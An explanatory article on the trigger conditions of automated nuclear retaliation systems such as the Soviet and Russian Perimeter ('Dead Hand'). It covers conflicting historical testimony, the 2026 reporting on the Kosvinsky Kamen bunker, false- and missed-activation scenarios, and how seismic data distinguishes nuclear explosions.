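# Trigger conditions and the risk of false activation in automated nuclear retaliation

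## What automated nuclear retaliation is and what it waits for

Automated nuclear retaliation uses machines to carry out some or all of the steps between a nuclear attack on a country and that country's nuclear response. It is meant to keep retaliation possible after the attack has killed or cut off the people who would normally order it. The best-known example is Perimeter (often called Dead Hand by Western writers), a backup command system that entered service in the Soviet Union in January 1985 and that Russia still operates. People who worked on Soviet nuclear forces have given conflicting accounts of how much of it runs without human involvement. The dispute resumed in September 2026, when three news organisations reported that Russia had rebuilt a mountain bunker linked to the system.

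Any automated nuclear retaliation system needs a trigger condition, the set of facts it must detect before it launches weapons or gives someone the authority to launch them. It detects those facts through indicators, which are measurable signs such as ground shock, a flash, radiation or a dead communication line. Each of these signs can also have causes other than a nuclear attack.

The trigger can therefore fail in two ways. A false activation happens when the system registers every condition it waits for, although no nuclear attack has eliminated the leadership. For example, an accidental explosion at a weapons depot might coincide with a communications failure, or a leader might survive a real attack and still be able to give orders over a channel that the system does not monitor. A missed activation happens when an attack has eliminated the leadership but the system never registers every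 condition, perhaps because one line to a wrecked command post still carries a signal. A false activation could start a nuclear war, while a missed activation leaves a country without the retaliation it had counted on. Both errors matter only while the system is armed, meaning that somebody has switched it into the state in which meeting the trigger condition has consequences.

### Decapitation

A threat of retaliation deters only if the attacker expects retaliation to follow. Missiles that survive in their silos do not guarantee it, because someone must still decide to launch them and get the order through. An attacker may therefore try to kill everyone authorized to order a nuclear launch or cut off their communications, which strategists call decapitation.

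The Soviet Union had particular reason to fear an attack on its leadership, because very few people could decide to launch a nuclear strike. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by the nuclear-forces analyst Pavel Podvig, the loss of the central command post and the top leadership could have ruled out any strike in reply. The nonproliferation specialist Jeffrey Lewis, cited in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026), adds that the leaders of such a hierarchical state also feared that everything beneath them would collapse once they were gone.

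The United States faced the same problem but relied less on equipment to check the conditions and transmit orders. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), the newspaper article that made the Soviet system public, American commanders had advance authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions closely resemble the Soviet ones. Bruce Blair, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, dated the American arrangements, known as pre-delegation, from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s.

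Automated retaliation also gives leaders more time to decide, because those who trust that it will happen even if they are killed have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on nuclear command and control, presented Perimeter as a safeguard against hasty launch because the leader could switch it on and wait to find out whether the missiles were real. This is a serious argument, but the trigger, rather than the leader, must then correctly identify an attack.

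### Three moments at which a country can launch

Launch on warning means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before any warhead has exploded. Launch under attack means firing after the first explosions on national territory, while the rest of the attack is still arriving. Retaliation after riding out an attack means firing whatever weapons survive once the attack is over.

Translation has confused these terms. Western texts often render the Russian *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* as launch on warning. Gennady Khromov, who worked for decades in the Soviet Military Industrial Commission, explained that it meant a launch under attack, after some warheads had already reached their targets. The 2001 chapter named launch on warning as a main Soviet option, but Podvig has since given a different account, based partly on what Khromov told him.

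*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) traces the Soviet choice to the late 1960s, when the government set up a commission to settle a dispute between rival missile designers over which weapons to build. The commission considered launch on warning but favoured riding out an attack. American missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy most Soviet silos, so planners could expect much of the force to survive. Geography also counted against a quick launch, because the Soviet Union had no radars stationed far forward and its leaders would have had too little time to judge a warning before the first warheads landed.

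One Soviet document that Podvig cites assumed that about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s the Soviet military also began to prepare for launch under attack, in which the order to launch would still come only after explosions. This meant hardening missiles so that they could take off after warheads had struck neighbouring silos.

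It is less certain whether Russia still waits. In its published nuclear doctrine of 2020, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it had "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" against itself or its allies, and a 2024 revision widened this to include massive launches of air and space weapons. Read literally, that permits launch on warning. Podvig suspects the wording may serve mainly to make an attacker less sure of the outcome, since the geography that shaped the older procedure has not changed.

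### From alarm to launch order

In peacetime, Soviet launch systems could not physically carry out a launch order. Several things had to happen first, and Podvig reconstructs them in this order:

1. The early-warning system raises an alarm and grades it, from "a single target" through "a group of targets" to "a massive launch". Lower command centres may check the alarm before it reaches the General Staff, the top body of the military command. A report of a massive launch may go up automatically, with the checking to follow.
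2. The duty officer at the General Staff opens a conference call with the country's leaders over a dedicated network. The participants probably have to include the head of state, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agree to act, they use their terminals, the so-called nuclear suitcases, to send the preliminary command.
3. The preliminary command makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order. It also permits at least one reserve command post to issue such an order itself, if set conditions are met. No missile leaves its silo at this stage.
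4. The General Staff waits for confirmation, which it expects to come as the detection of nuclear explosions on national territory.
5. The leaders may now issue the launch order, or decline to. Khromov thought that Soviet leaders might have let a single missile, or even a single explosion, pass as an accident.

If the leaders stop communicating after the third step, the reserve post must confirm the explosions and establish that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are gone. Reserve posts can be bunkers, aircraft or trains, and they receive the preliminary command while the ordinary chain of command still works.

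The preliminary command unlocks the machinery for the leaders' own use and arms the system that will act without them. Podvig notes that the threshold for sending it is not prohibitively high, because it is not a launch order. In a surprise attack, the leaders would send it on early-warning data alone, when they know least about whether the attack is real. In a slow crisis, they might send it without any alarm. The 2001 chapter describes a preliminary command that accompanies a general move to high alert and is based on a political assessment of the situation.

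The designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. That target covers only launches nobody ordered, so it is little guide to the risk that the proper people will send a command for a bad reason. Yarynich recounted in a book on nuclear command that the Rocket Forces' command centre once sent the preliminary command by mistake. One missile division raised its readiness, and the others recognised the error.

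### The command missiles

An order to retaliate from a reserve post still has to reach the weapons, and by then the landlines and radio masts may have been destroyed. Perimeter, in the narrow sense, is a set of several missiles that solve this problem by carrying a radio transmitter in place of a warhead. They fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order and its authorising codes for 20 to 50 minutes, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*. Silo missiles that pick up the signal can launch without any action by their crews. Later versions can also reach mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers.

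The first command missile was a converted silo-based intercontinental missile. Two mobile types, Gorn and Sirena, followed. Khodorkovsky mentions a successor, Sirena-M, that Russia planned to deliver by 2025.

This is the best-attested part of the system, because outsiders watched it work. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. Blair reconstructed the events from interviews with American officials and with Russians who had designed and operated the system. The General Staff, in a simulated war room in Leningrad, sent a coded message to a radio station near Moscow. The station sent a launch order to a command missile at the Kapustin Yar test site. That missile flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a heavy SS-18 missile there, which launched from its silo and flew to a test area in Kamchatka.

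The exercise proved that the order could travel from a transmitter to a distant silo with no crew in between, but it did not show who or what would decide to send the order in a war. Much of the later confusion comes from failing to separate how the order is transmitted from how the decision to send it is made. Missiles that launch without their crews are automatic in one sense, but a person may still have given the command. The names add to the confusion. In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) uses Dead Hand as a loose label for the whole Soviet approach to command and Perimeter for only one of its communication channels, whereas most writers use both names for the whole arrangement, including the reserve post.

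### Who takes the last step

Russian sources distinguish an automated mode from an automatic one. In automated mode, the equipment gathers and presents signs of an attack, and a person orders the launch. In automatic mode, the machine orders the launch once the conditions are met. In both modes, leaders must have armed the system beforehand.

In the early 1990s BDM, an American defence contractor, interviewed former Soviet officers and officials. Their testimony is the fullest on which mode the Soviet Union built, but they contradict one another. The National Security Archive published the interviews with an introduction by Burr and Savranskaya (2009), *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

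Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, described a system that the leadership would switch on only in a crisis. Once it was on, a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger the launch of all the missiles, even if every commander were dead. Vitaly Katayev, a senior adviser in the Communist Party Central Committee's defence industry department, called the system "definitely operational" by the early 1980s. He also said that someone had to activate it by hand in a crisis before the sensors could trigger a launch.

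Viktor Surikov, who had been deputy director of the main Soviet missile research institute, agreed that engineers had designed an automatic trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors. But he said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice, whereas Korobushin remembered the system as deployed. Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine from 1984 to 1990, agreed with Surikov about the outcome, saying that the Soviets had looked into such systems but "considered them too dangerous and unreliable and halted their development."

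Blair's account changed over the years. In 1993 he wrote that a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was "totally automated", which leaves the team little to decide. Yarynich, his source, later made clear that officers in a protected command post made the final decision. Burr and Savranskaya list a 2003 article by Blair among the works that describe the system as having an automatic trigger, but by 2007 he was calling it semi-automatic.

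One version was certainly planned. According to the 2001 chapter, the original plan allowed the supreme commander to activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack. The command missiles would then launch automatically unless an order to stop arrived within a fixed time. The advantage was that a leader who had been misled could cancel the launch. The planners dropped the idea because they could not rule out that the countdown would be impossible to stop once it had started.

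In contrast to all these memories, the only document from the time is a 1985 internal memorandum by Oleg Belyakov, head of the Central Committee's defence industry department. He complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. Leaders would have activated the system in a crisis and, he added in brackets, notified the adversary. Notification would have made the system a deterrent, since a trigger the enemy does not know about cannot discourage a decapitating strike.

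The memorandum is strong evidence against Korobushin's and Katayev's accounts. Belyakov ran the department in which Katayev worked, and he would hardly have pressed for a system that was already on duty. The memorandum does not settle everything, because equipment can have a capability that nobody has adopted as policy. In 2006 Podvig wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". Twenty years later he grants that the system could run in automatic mode in the 1980s, and holds only that the Soviet Union did not operate it that way. If that is right, Korobushin and Katayev may have been describing what the hardware could do, and Danilevich what the leadership would allow. This reading would reconcile most of the testimony, though not Surikov's story about Korobushin.

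The written record is not enough to settle the matter. The 2001 chapter warns that almost no information exists about the Russian command system and that its own description draws on a few unclassified reports, chiefly by Blair and Yarynich. Podvig also relies on Yarynich's book for the preliminary command and the conditions under which the reserve post may act. Several accounts that seem to confirm one another therefore depend partly on Yarynich. Khromov, speaking from his own career, supports the claim that the order had to wait for explosions. There is no comparable support for the autonomy of the officers in the reserve post, and Podvig calls its extent unknown. The BDM interviews have the usual weaknesses of oral history, including the passage of years and selective recall.

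### The bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen

On 26 September 2026 the Danish outlet Danwatch, *The Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, published a joint investigation into Object 1335, a command bunker inside the mountain Kosvinsky Kamen in the northern Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) draws on more than two million Russian military procurement documents, which its reporters copied from a public database. Between 2018 and 2024 the Russian military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site, and enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) adds that the documents mention at least 24 underground chambers, and that the main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart.

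Purchases of steel and cable show that somebody built something very large, but not what logic runs on the equipment inside. The Moscow news outlet BFM.ru reported in *The Times: Россия вновь активировала ядерный объект «Мертвая рука»* (2026) that *The Times*, the sister paper of *The Sunday Times*, conceded it could not confirm the exact purpose of some parts of the site. BFM.ru also quoted Arbatov, of the Russian Academy of Sciences, who regards foreign press reports about the system as mostly conjecture.

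The investigators relied on Russian officers' published accounts for the link to Perimeter. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, had helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. He wrote in 2022 that Object 1335 was preparing to put Perimeter's automation on experimental combat duty. A Colonel Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the site had gone on full combat duty in 2023. The statement that drew the most attention was Khalin's claim, in a newspaper for missile veterans, that Russia's leaders now had the means to retaliate "both in automated and in automatic mode". Khalin is well placed to know, but he was praising his own work to old colleagues, and he did not say which mode Russia uses.

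Khodorkovsky, the exiled businessman who founded the Dossier Center, takes Khalin's sentence to mean that modernisation lets the leadership remove the last human safeguard by selecting automatic mode. He argues that an officer in the bunker, unlike a circuit, can hesitate and check the information again.

Podvig rejects the claim that the site was revived. "Nothing was ever deactivated," he told The Insider. He points to a photograph, found by the Dossier Center itself, of a poster on the history of the military unit that runs the site. According to the poster, the first proposals date from 1975 to 1980, and surveyors confirmed in 1981 that radio waves pass unusually well through the mountain's rock. Construction began in 1982 and has continued since. This history is hard to reconcile with Danwatch's account of a site that analysts had thought dormant for decades. It is consistent with Andreyev's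 date if new equipment went on duty in 2023 in a bunker that was already operating.

Analysts also disagree about the reasons for the upgrade. *Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"* (Есина, 2026), published in the Russian government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, quotes Lewis, who believes that growing American capabilities worry Russia, and the Norwegian intelligence lecturer Tom Røseth, who links the upgrade to the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. Podvig doesn't see the upgrade as paranoid, since any nuclear state needs a command system that can survive an attack.

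In answering Khalin, Podvig points out that automatic mode is old and also doubts that it differs much from having an officer issue the order. Suppose the rule is to issue the order when a set of conditions is met. Either an officer deep in a mountain sees a red light and turns a key, or the signal behind the light goes straight to the key's circuit. The difference depends on how free the officer is to disbelieve the light, and Yarynich's word is the only evidence about this in the sources. Podvig is more troubled by automation at an earlier stage, when computers assess the early-warning data and leaders have only minutes to decide whether to send the preliminary command.

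## The rule a machine would apply, and what the rule leaves out

Whether an officer or a circuit turns the key, somebody must first write down when it should turn. The fullest published version of that rule comes from Yarynich. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, an article for *Wired* magazine, set it out as a chain of if/then steps:

1. A high official switches the system on during a crisis.
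2. The system monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs that a nuclear weapon has hit Soviet soil.
3. If it registers such signs, it checks whether any link to the General Staff's war room still works.
4. If every link is dead, it passes launch authority at once to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker. If a link still works, and between 15 minutes and an hour goes by without further signs of attack, it shuts down. An open line is taken to mean that someone is alive who could order retaliation.

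As a logical expression, the rule is:

**authority passes = armed AND explosion AND line dead AND NOT timed out**

"Timed out" means that a waiting period has ended with a link still open. A fully automatic system could use the same expression with "launch" on the left-hand side. Only one of the 16 possible combinations of the four yes-or-no terms passes authority. But one event can change several terms at once, so that low proportion is weak evidence that the rule would rarely go wrong.

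Suppose the waiting period is 30 minutes and an enemy strikes Moscow:

| Time | Event | Armed | Explosion | Line dead | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Leaders switch the system on after a missile warning | yes | no | no | no |
| 12:10 | A warhead kills the leaders, but one buried cable to the war room still carries a signal | yes | yes | no | no |
| 12:25 | A second warhead explodes and the wait starts again | yes | yes | no | no |
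| 12:40 | The cable's backup battery runs out | yes | yes | yes | no |

Authority passes to the bunker at 12:40. If the battery had lasted until 13:00, the wait would have ended at 12:55 and the system would have shut down, even though the leaders had been dead for 45 minutes. The cable would have failed five minutes later, too late to prevent the missed activation.

The last link must fail less than one waiting period after the latest explosion. A link that had already failed when the bomb went off also satisfies the rule, and Thompson mentions no limit on how much earlier it may have failed.

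### Other versions of the rule

Other accounts give the same basic conditions of prior permission, explosions and silence, but differ on where the explosions must occur and who must fall silent. In the most recent account, Mikhail Khodarenok, a retired Russian colonel, told the Russian news outlet Vesti in September 2026 that Perimeter acts after a "series" of nuclear strikes.

| Account | Explosions | Who must be silent | Waiting period |
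|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson, from Yarynich | A nuclear weapon on Soviet soil | The General Staff's war room, on every link | 15 to 60 minutes |
| Blair, 1993 | Nuclear explosions "in the vicinity" of the radio station near Moscow | The General Staff | None mentioned |
| *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, 2001 | Nuclear explosions within national territory | The supreme commander | None mentioned |
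| Podvig, 2025 | Confirmed nuclear explosions on national territory | The leadership and the General Staff's central command post | None mentioned |
| Khodarenok, 2026 | A series of nuclear strikes on national territory | The top military and political leadership | None mentioned |

These differences would matter if, for example, a bomb destroyed the General Staff while the president was in an aircraft and still in radio contact with the reserve post. Authority would pass to the bunker in Thompson's and Blair's versions even though the president was alive, but not in the 2001 chapter's or Podvig's. The differences may come from paraphrase rather than from different designs, since several of these accounts depend on Yarynich and no one has published the actual logic.

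### What the conditions stand in for

The leaders who arm such a system mean to authorise retaliation for an attack that removes them, but the equipment can detect only explosions and lost communications. "Attack" here means a nuclear explosion that a particular enemy intended and that was large enough to warrant a full-scale reply. "Removes them" means that no lawful successor can act and that the leadership's silence is not a decision to hold fire.

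An explosion is still much better evidence than a radar alarm. Thompson points out that detonations at home are far easier to confirm than launches on another continent. Khromov treats the first impacts as definitive in notes that Podvig translated on his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019). An explosion confirms that the missiles on the radar screen were real, but not who sent them, whether they meant to, or how many more are coming. In the ordinary procedure, leaders weigh those questions before they respond. The reserve rule applies only when those leaders are gone, and none of its four conditions addresses those questions.

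Some Russian specialists doubt that an explosion is enough to justify massive retaliation. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, argued that such a response would be unjustified even if the warning system had detected a launch and the warhead had landed on protected territory. The launch might have been a mistake, a terrorist act or an exercise gone wrong, and the warhead might not have been nuclear. Ryabikhin, a former Soviet air force officer, also doubted that programmers could foresee every natural event, operator error and provocation and include them all in an early-warning system's algorithms.

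The designers of the Soviet warning system took the opposite view. According to Ryabikhin, they argued that highly qualified professionals write the algorithm and keep testing and improving it, whereas an operator has less training and may be in a poor emotional state. This argument is reasonable for recognising a missile, because the designers can compare their algorithm with real launches and sun glare. It is much weaker for judging who attacked and why, because no country has suffered a decapitating nuclear strike from which they could learn.

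A designer can add conditions to the rule, but each one makes it more likely to miss a real attack. Carter (1985), writing in *Scientific American*, described two duties that a nuclear command system must reconcile. Negative control means that forces do not shoot until told, and positive control means that they respond reliably to authentic orders. A condition joined to the rule by AND strengthens negative control but weakens positive control, because it can block an activation but never cause one. Suppose a real decapitating attack would satisfy the original rule nine times out of ten, and each added condition would hold in nine out of ten of the remaining cases. After three additions, the rule would work with probability 0.9 × 0.9³, or about 0.66, so missed activations would rise from 10 percent to 34 percent.

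### Small numbers of explosions

If a foreign crew launches one missile by mistake while the system is armed, the system's response depends on where the warhead explodes. An explosion in Siberia leaves the line to the General Staff open, so the system shuts down when the waiting period ends, as it should. If the warhead hits the General Staff, all the conditions are met within seconds. The explosion condition cannot distinguish this accident from an attack because it doesn't take into account intent or the number of explosions. Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for such an accident if they had survived it.

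Requiring several explosions would help, and Khodarenok's "series" and the plural in the 2001 chapter may reflect such a requirement. But with a threshold of five explosions, an attacker could use four without setting off the system. Four might be enough to decapitate the country, depending on how well protected its command posts are. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives a calculation for hardened targets. If each warhead has an even chance of landing close enough to destroy the target, six warheads are needed for a probability above 98 percent, since 1 − 0.5⁶ is 0.984. Against such missiles, a threshold of five has little downside. But if each warhead has a 90 percent chance, two are enough for 99 percent, and the same threshold would let a successful decapitation go unanswered. Designers would therefore have to revise the threshold whenever an adversary's missiles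 became more accurate.

A country's own weapon could also explode by accident. Podvig lists two armed Soviet missiles that blew up in their silos in 1967, and another that exploded in 1977 while a crew was loading it onto a submarine in Kamchatka. Its warhead landed in the water undamaged. None of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion, and Podvig thinks that a nuclear explosion would probably not have led to nuclear escalation in most cases. At a remote base, the open line to Moscow would protect against a false activation. If the line were down, that protection would be gone, because the explosion condition would be met whether the weapon was incoming or the country's own.

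The designer could tell the system to ignore explosions at the country's own nuclear bases, but this would discard some of the best evidence of an attack, because those bases are among the first places a real attacker would hit. A narrower rule would ignore a single explosion at a base but count several at different bases. This would discard less evidence, but the designer would again have to choose how many explosions are enough.

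A limited strike is harder to deal with. Suppose an enemy deliberately uses two weapons against the leadership and none against cities or missile fields. The trigger is literally correct, because an attack has happened and the leadership is gone, but the reply is too large. Blair described the output of the Soviet system as a massive salvo, and the rule as reported offers no smaller option. A threshold high enough to exclude this strike would also exclude the decapitation that the system exists to answer. The alternative is to match the reply to the number of explosions, but then someone must choose the targets for a small reply in advance, without knowing what the war is about or whether the enemy has offered to stop.

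### Who sent the bomb

*False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a 2016 RAND Corporation paper by Barrett, contains the best-developed case of mistaken identity. In the scenario, disputes over missile defence and energy have grown into a standoff between Russia and several NATO members. Russian leaders raise the alert level and secretly arm the system, giving an official in a bunker near Moscow the ability to launch. The bunker has several separate channels to headquarters, but heavy traffic and apparent cyberattacks are already disrupting them.

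Two days later, terrorists with apocalyptic beliefs explode a nuclear weapon near Washington. Two minutes later, another goes off in the Moscow region. The Moscow bomb sets off the sensors and cuts the bunker's links to headquarters and its ordinary radio and television reception, but some links to the nuclear forces survive. The official has felt the blast, and the console shows every required sign of a nuclear attack. He can launch at the United States within the next hour, but he has no other information and does not know that Washington has also been hit.

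All four conditions hold here, and none of the equipment has malfunctioned. The system is armed, a nuclear weapon has exploded on Russian soil, the line is dead, and no waiting period has ended. The rule fails because none of its conditions covers who detonated the weapon. Arming the system only in a crisis does not help, because a crisis makes the United States the obvious suspect. Barrett adds that the mistake would be especially likely if the terrorists used a bomb built by a nuclear state, and that Russian decision-makers might blame the United States even if no one had seen an incoming missile.

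The most natural addition is to require that the early-warning system tracked missiles before the explosion. The ordinary chain of command already had a similar requirement. According to the 2001 chapter, the supreme commander could issue the launch order and its codes only after a "missile attack" signal, which normally required satellites to detect the launches and radars to confirm them. The chapter does not list that signal among the conditions for a reserve launch, and a leader who armed the system in a slow crisis might do so without any alarm. If the signal were also a condition in the bunker, Barrett's terrorists could not satisfy the rule.

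If activation required a signal from the warning system, the machine would fail to activate whenever that system missed a real attack. The chapter notes that the system could detect submarine launches from only certain parts of the oceans, and Barrett notes that Russia had no working early-warning satellites from 2014 until November 2015. An enemy who learned of the requirement would have a strong reason to smuggle in a bomb or use weapons that fly below the radar. The signal would also have to reach the bunker before the lines to it failed.

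A designer could reduce this drawback by using some information only as a veto. The bunker could then launch unless it received proof that the United States was not responsible. Losing its receivers would not block retaliation, as it would if the bunker had to receive proof of American responsibility, and news of the Washington explosion could still stop a mistaken launch. The veto would not have helped in Barrett's scenario, where the bomb also silenced the radio and television. It would need a receiver that survives the blast, and it would give an enemy a reason to forge evidence that blocks retaliation.

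A strike by a third country raises the same difficulty in a more dangerous form. Barrett, using China as the example, points out that such a strike would likely hit communications and set off explosions at almost the same time, which the system would register as an American strike. As with a limited strike, the trigger would correctly detect that an attack had removed the leadership, but the missiles would go to the wrong country.

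Missile tracks can help with this case because they show where an attack comes from. In January 1978, according to Podvig, the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran its combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The resulting false alarm reached the General Staff as a missile attack from China. The report identified a country as the attacker, which a seismometer reading cannot do. The track of a submarine-launched missile is less informative because it begins in open water. A rule that withheld authority whenever the origin was uncertain would therefore fail against a submarine attack, which can also leave leaders little time to react.

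*Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), from Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, includes a 1985 memorandum that proposed announcing that the system is on. Such an announcement could also increase this risk, because a third party could learn from it when a single bomb in Moscow might start a war between two other countries.

### A burst high above the country

A nuclear weapon that explodes far above the ground can damage electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, while causing little of the ground shock and air pressure that a surface explosion would. Whether such a burst meets the explosion condition depends on which sensor readings the rule requires. If a flash is enough, the condition is met, and the pulse may also disable the communication lines, so authority may pass to the bunker even though the leaders are unhurt. If the rule requires shock or pressure at ground level,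 the same burst does not meet the condition.

The stricter requirement seems the better choice, but it could keep the system from responding to a real attack. An attacker might first detonate a nuclear weapon at high altitude to disable communications, then strike the leadership. If the electromagnetic pulse from the first explosion also damaged the ground sensors, they would fail to detect the later ones. Protecting the sensors against the pulse would lower that risk without loosening the rule.

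Even a strict rule may not restrain the person who applies it. Barrett argues that operators could read a communications failure caused by an electromagnetic pulse or a cyberattack as the result or the opening move of a large nuclear strike. Knowing that an adversary has such weapons makes that reading more likely. An officer who thinks this way treats the lost communications as evidence of the explosion, although the rule requires separate evidence of each.

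### Leaders who are alive but silent

The dead-line condition checks whether communications equipment is working, which does not show whether the leaders are alive. The Federation of American Scientists page *Strategic Command and Control* reports that in the late 1990s, Russia's central command system periodically dropped into a "loss of regime" mode, a neutral state in which it could not send commands. If a nuclear weapon had exploded in Russia during one of those lapses, with the retaliation system armed and the outage extending to the links it monitored, the rule would have treated the president and the generals as dead even if they were unharmed.

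The rule also tests only for a link to the General Staff's war room, so this condition can be met even if a deputy minister or a commander elsewhere has survived and might be entitled to take over. Thompson writes that authority passes straight to the bunker and bypasses "layers and layers of normal command authority". The person who receives it could be a senior minister sent there during the crisis, or a 25-year-old junior officer who happened to be on shift.

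Podvig's version removes part of the problem by requiring the loss of both the leadership and the central command post. A designer could also require silence from other command posts and from every lawful successor. But in a real attack, each added channel must also fail before the system retaliates, and a channel that carries a signal from an unmanned transmitter could block retaliation indefinitely. The designer could reduce this risk by requiring a live person to answer a coded question at regular intervals, but the system might then count injured or busy survivors as dead.

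Leaders who survive a single explosion may also stay silent because they have chosen not to retaliate. Under Yarynich's rule, they need only keep the line open until the wait ends, but if it fails ten minutes before then, the system cannot distinguish their choice from their deaths. An explicit order to hold fire, which the system would store and obey, would solve this problem. It would also create a new kind of missed activation, since leaders might send the order after the first explosion and die in a second. To prevent that, the order would have to expire, and the designer would have to decide when.

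### Thresholds, sensors and resets

Even if designers agreed on the conditions, they would still have to set numerical thresholds for them. Suppose five sensor stations monitor for an explosion, and each has an 80 percent chance of surviving a real attack and reporting it. If one report is enough, the network misses the attack about 0.03 percent of the time. If three are required, it misses about 6 percent of the time, but false alarms become less likely. If each station has a 1 percent chance of a false report in a given period, the chance of a false alarm is about 5 percent when one report is enough and about 1 in 100,000 when three are required. These figures assume that the stations fail independently, so they would not hold if a single event affected all of them.

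Where the sensors are placed determines what they can detect. Blair's sensors near the Moscow radio station would detect a strike on the capital, and short cables could connect them to the equipment that forms the launch order. But they could not distinguish a single bomb in Moscow from a nationwide attack that included the city. A nationwide network could count and map explosions, and Carter mentions recording where the bombs fell as one function of warning sensors. A condition based on the scale of an attack needs this information, but it has to travel over long lines that the attack may cut. A rule that counted only the reports received would then register a very large attack as a small one.

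The waiting period involves a similar choice. A short wait risks shutting the system down while a damaged line is still failing, as in the case of the cable and its battery. A long wait leaves more time for an unrelated fault to satisfy the rule after an accidental explosion. If such faults occur at a low, steady rate, a one-hour wait is about four times as likely to include one as a 15-minute wait. In Barrett's diagram of how a false launch could happen, a communications failure must occur close in time to the apparent explosion. A designer could build that into the rule by ignoring any line that failed long before the explosion, but an enemy could then sabotage the lines, wait until the outage was too old to count, and strike.

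Thompson's account also leaves open what happens after a shutdown. If the system stays off until someone switches it on again, an attacker could explode one weapon far from Moscow, wait an hour, and then kill the leaders while the system is off. If a new explosion restarts the system, that plan would not work, but the shutdown protects against a false activation only until the next explosion. Leaders who are still alive can switch the system off or on themselves.

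It is also unclear what happens if a line comes back after authority has passed to the bunker. A restored link suggests that the failure was technical, so the sensible rule would be to take the authority back at once. But the people in the bunker would need to know that the voice on the line belonged to their own government, and an enemy who had just destroyed that government would have a strong reason to imitate it. Requiring a valid code would keep out most impostors, but also a surviving leader who had lost the code in the attack.

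## Ground shock and air pressure as signs of a nuclear explosion

Barrett lists four kinds of sensor for Perimeter's explosion condition, two of which measure mechanical effects. Seismometers record ground shock, and pressure gauges record the blast wave in the air. A warhead exploding near Moscow would set off both. But earthquakes and mine blasts also shake the ground, and a chemical explosion produces the same kind of pressure wave as a nuclear one. Most public knowledge about telling these causes apart comes from seismologists who watch for secret nuclear tests.

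### How an explosion shakes the ground

An underground explosion sends several kinds of wave through the rock. P waves compress and stretch the rock along their direction of travel and arrive first. S waves move it from side to side and travel a little more than half as fast. Surface waves run along the ground and arrive last. Seismologists calculate the body-wave magnitude, written m_b, from the size of the P waves, corrected for distance. An increase of one in magnitude means waves ten times as large.

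For an explosion deep in the hard rock of the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the standard relation is:

**m_b = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y**

Y is the yield in kilotons of TNT. At the Nevada Test Site, where the deep rock absorbs more of the waves' energy, the relation is m_b = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y.

| Yield | Magnitude at Semipalatinsk | Magnitude in Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 4.45 | 3.92 |
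| 10 kilotons | 5.20 | 4.73 |
| 100 kilotons | 5.95 | 5.54 |
| 1 megaton | 6.70 | 6.35 |

A magnitude of 5 therefore means about 5 kilotons at Semipalatinsk but about 22 in Nevada. Research in the 1970s revealed this difference, yet the US government took more than ten years to change how it estimated Soviet yields, according to Richards and Kim (1997), two seismologists at Columbia University. A trigger that used a similar conversion could keep a wrong constant for even longer, because the error might not show until an attack.

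Earthquakes often reach these magnitudes. In a typical year the world has roughly 1,300 earthquakes of magnitude 5 to 5.9 and 130 of magnitude 6 to 6.9, so a shock as large as that of a 100-kiloton underground test happens somewhere every two or three days. Few happen near Moscow, which stands on old, stable crust. Sensors close to the capital, as in Blair's account, would therefore pick up far fewer natural shocks that could be mistaken for a nuclear explosion than a network covering all of Russia would. The wider network would include Kamchatka, where Russia bases missile submarines and where an earthquake of magnitude 8.8 struck offshore in July 2025.

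The formula holds only for explosions completely enclosed by rock. A warhead that explodes in the air releases most of its energy as blast, heat and light. Rock is about 2,000 times as dense as air, so the ground reflects most of the blast wave, and only a small fraction of the energy continues as seismic waves. Even underground, the strength of the seismic waves depends on contact with the rock. Richards and Kim equate magnitude 3 with about a twentieth of a kiloton for an explosion tightly packed in rock, but with a few kilotons for one in a very large cavity.

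Analysts can use this effect to work out where an explosion happened. *New data sheds further light on description of incidents reported in North-Russia*, by the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR, examines an accident near Arkhangelsk on 8 August 2019. Because seismometers recorded the explosion, NORSAR concluded that it must have taken place on the ground or in contact with it, for example on water.

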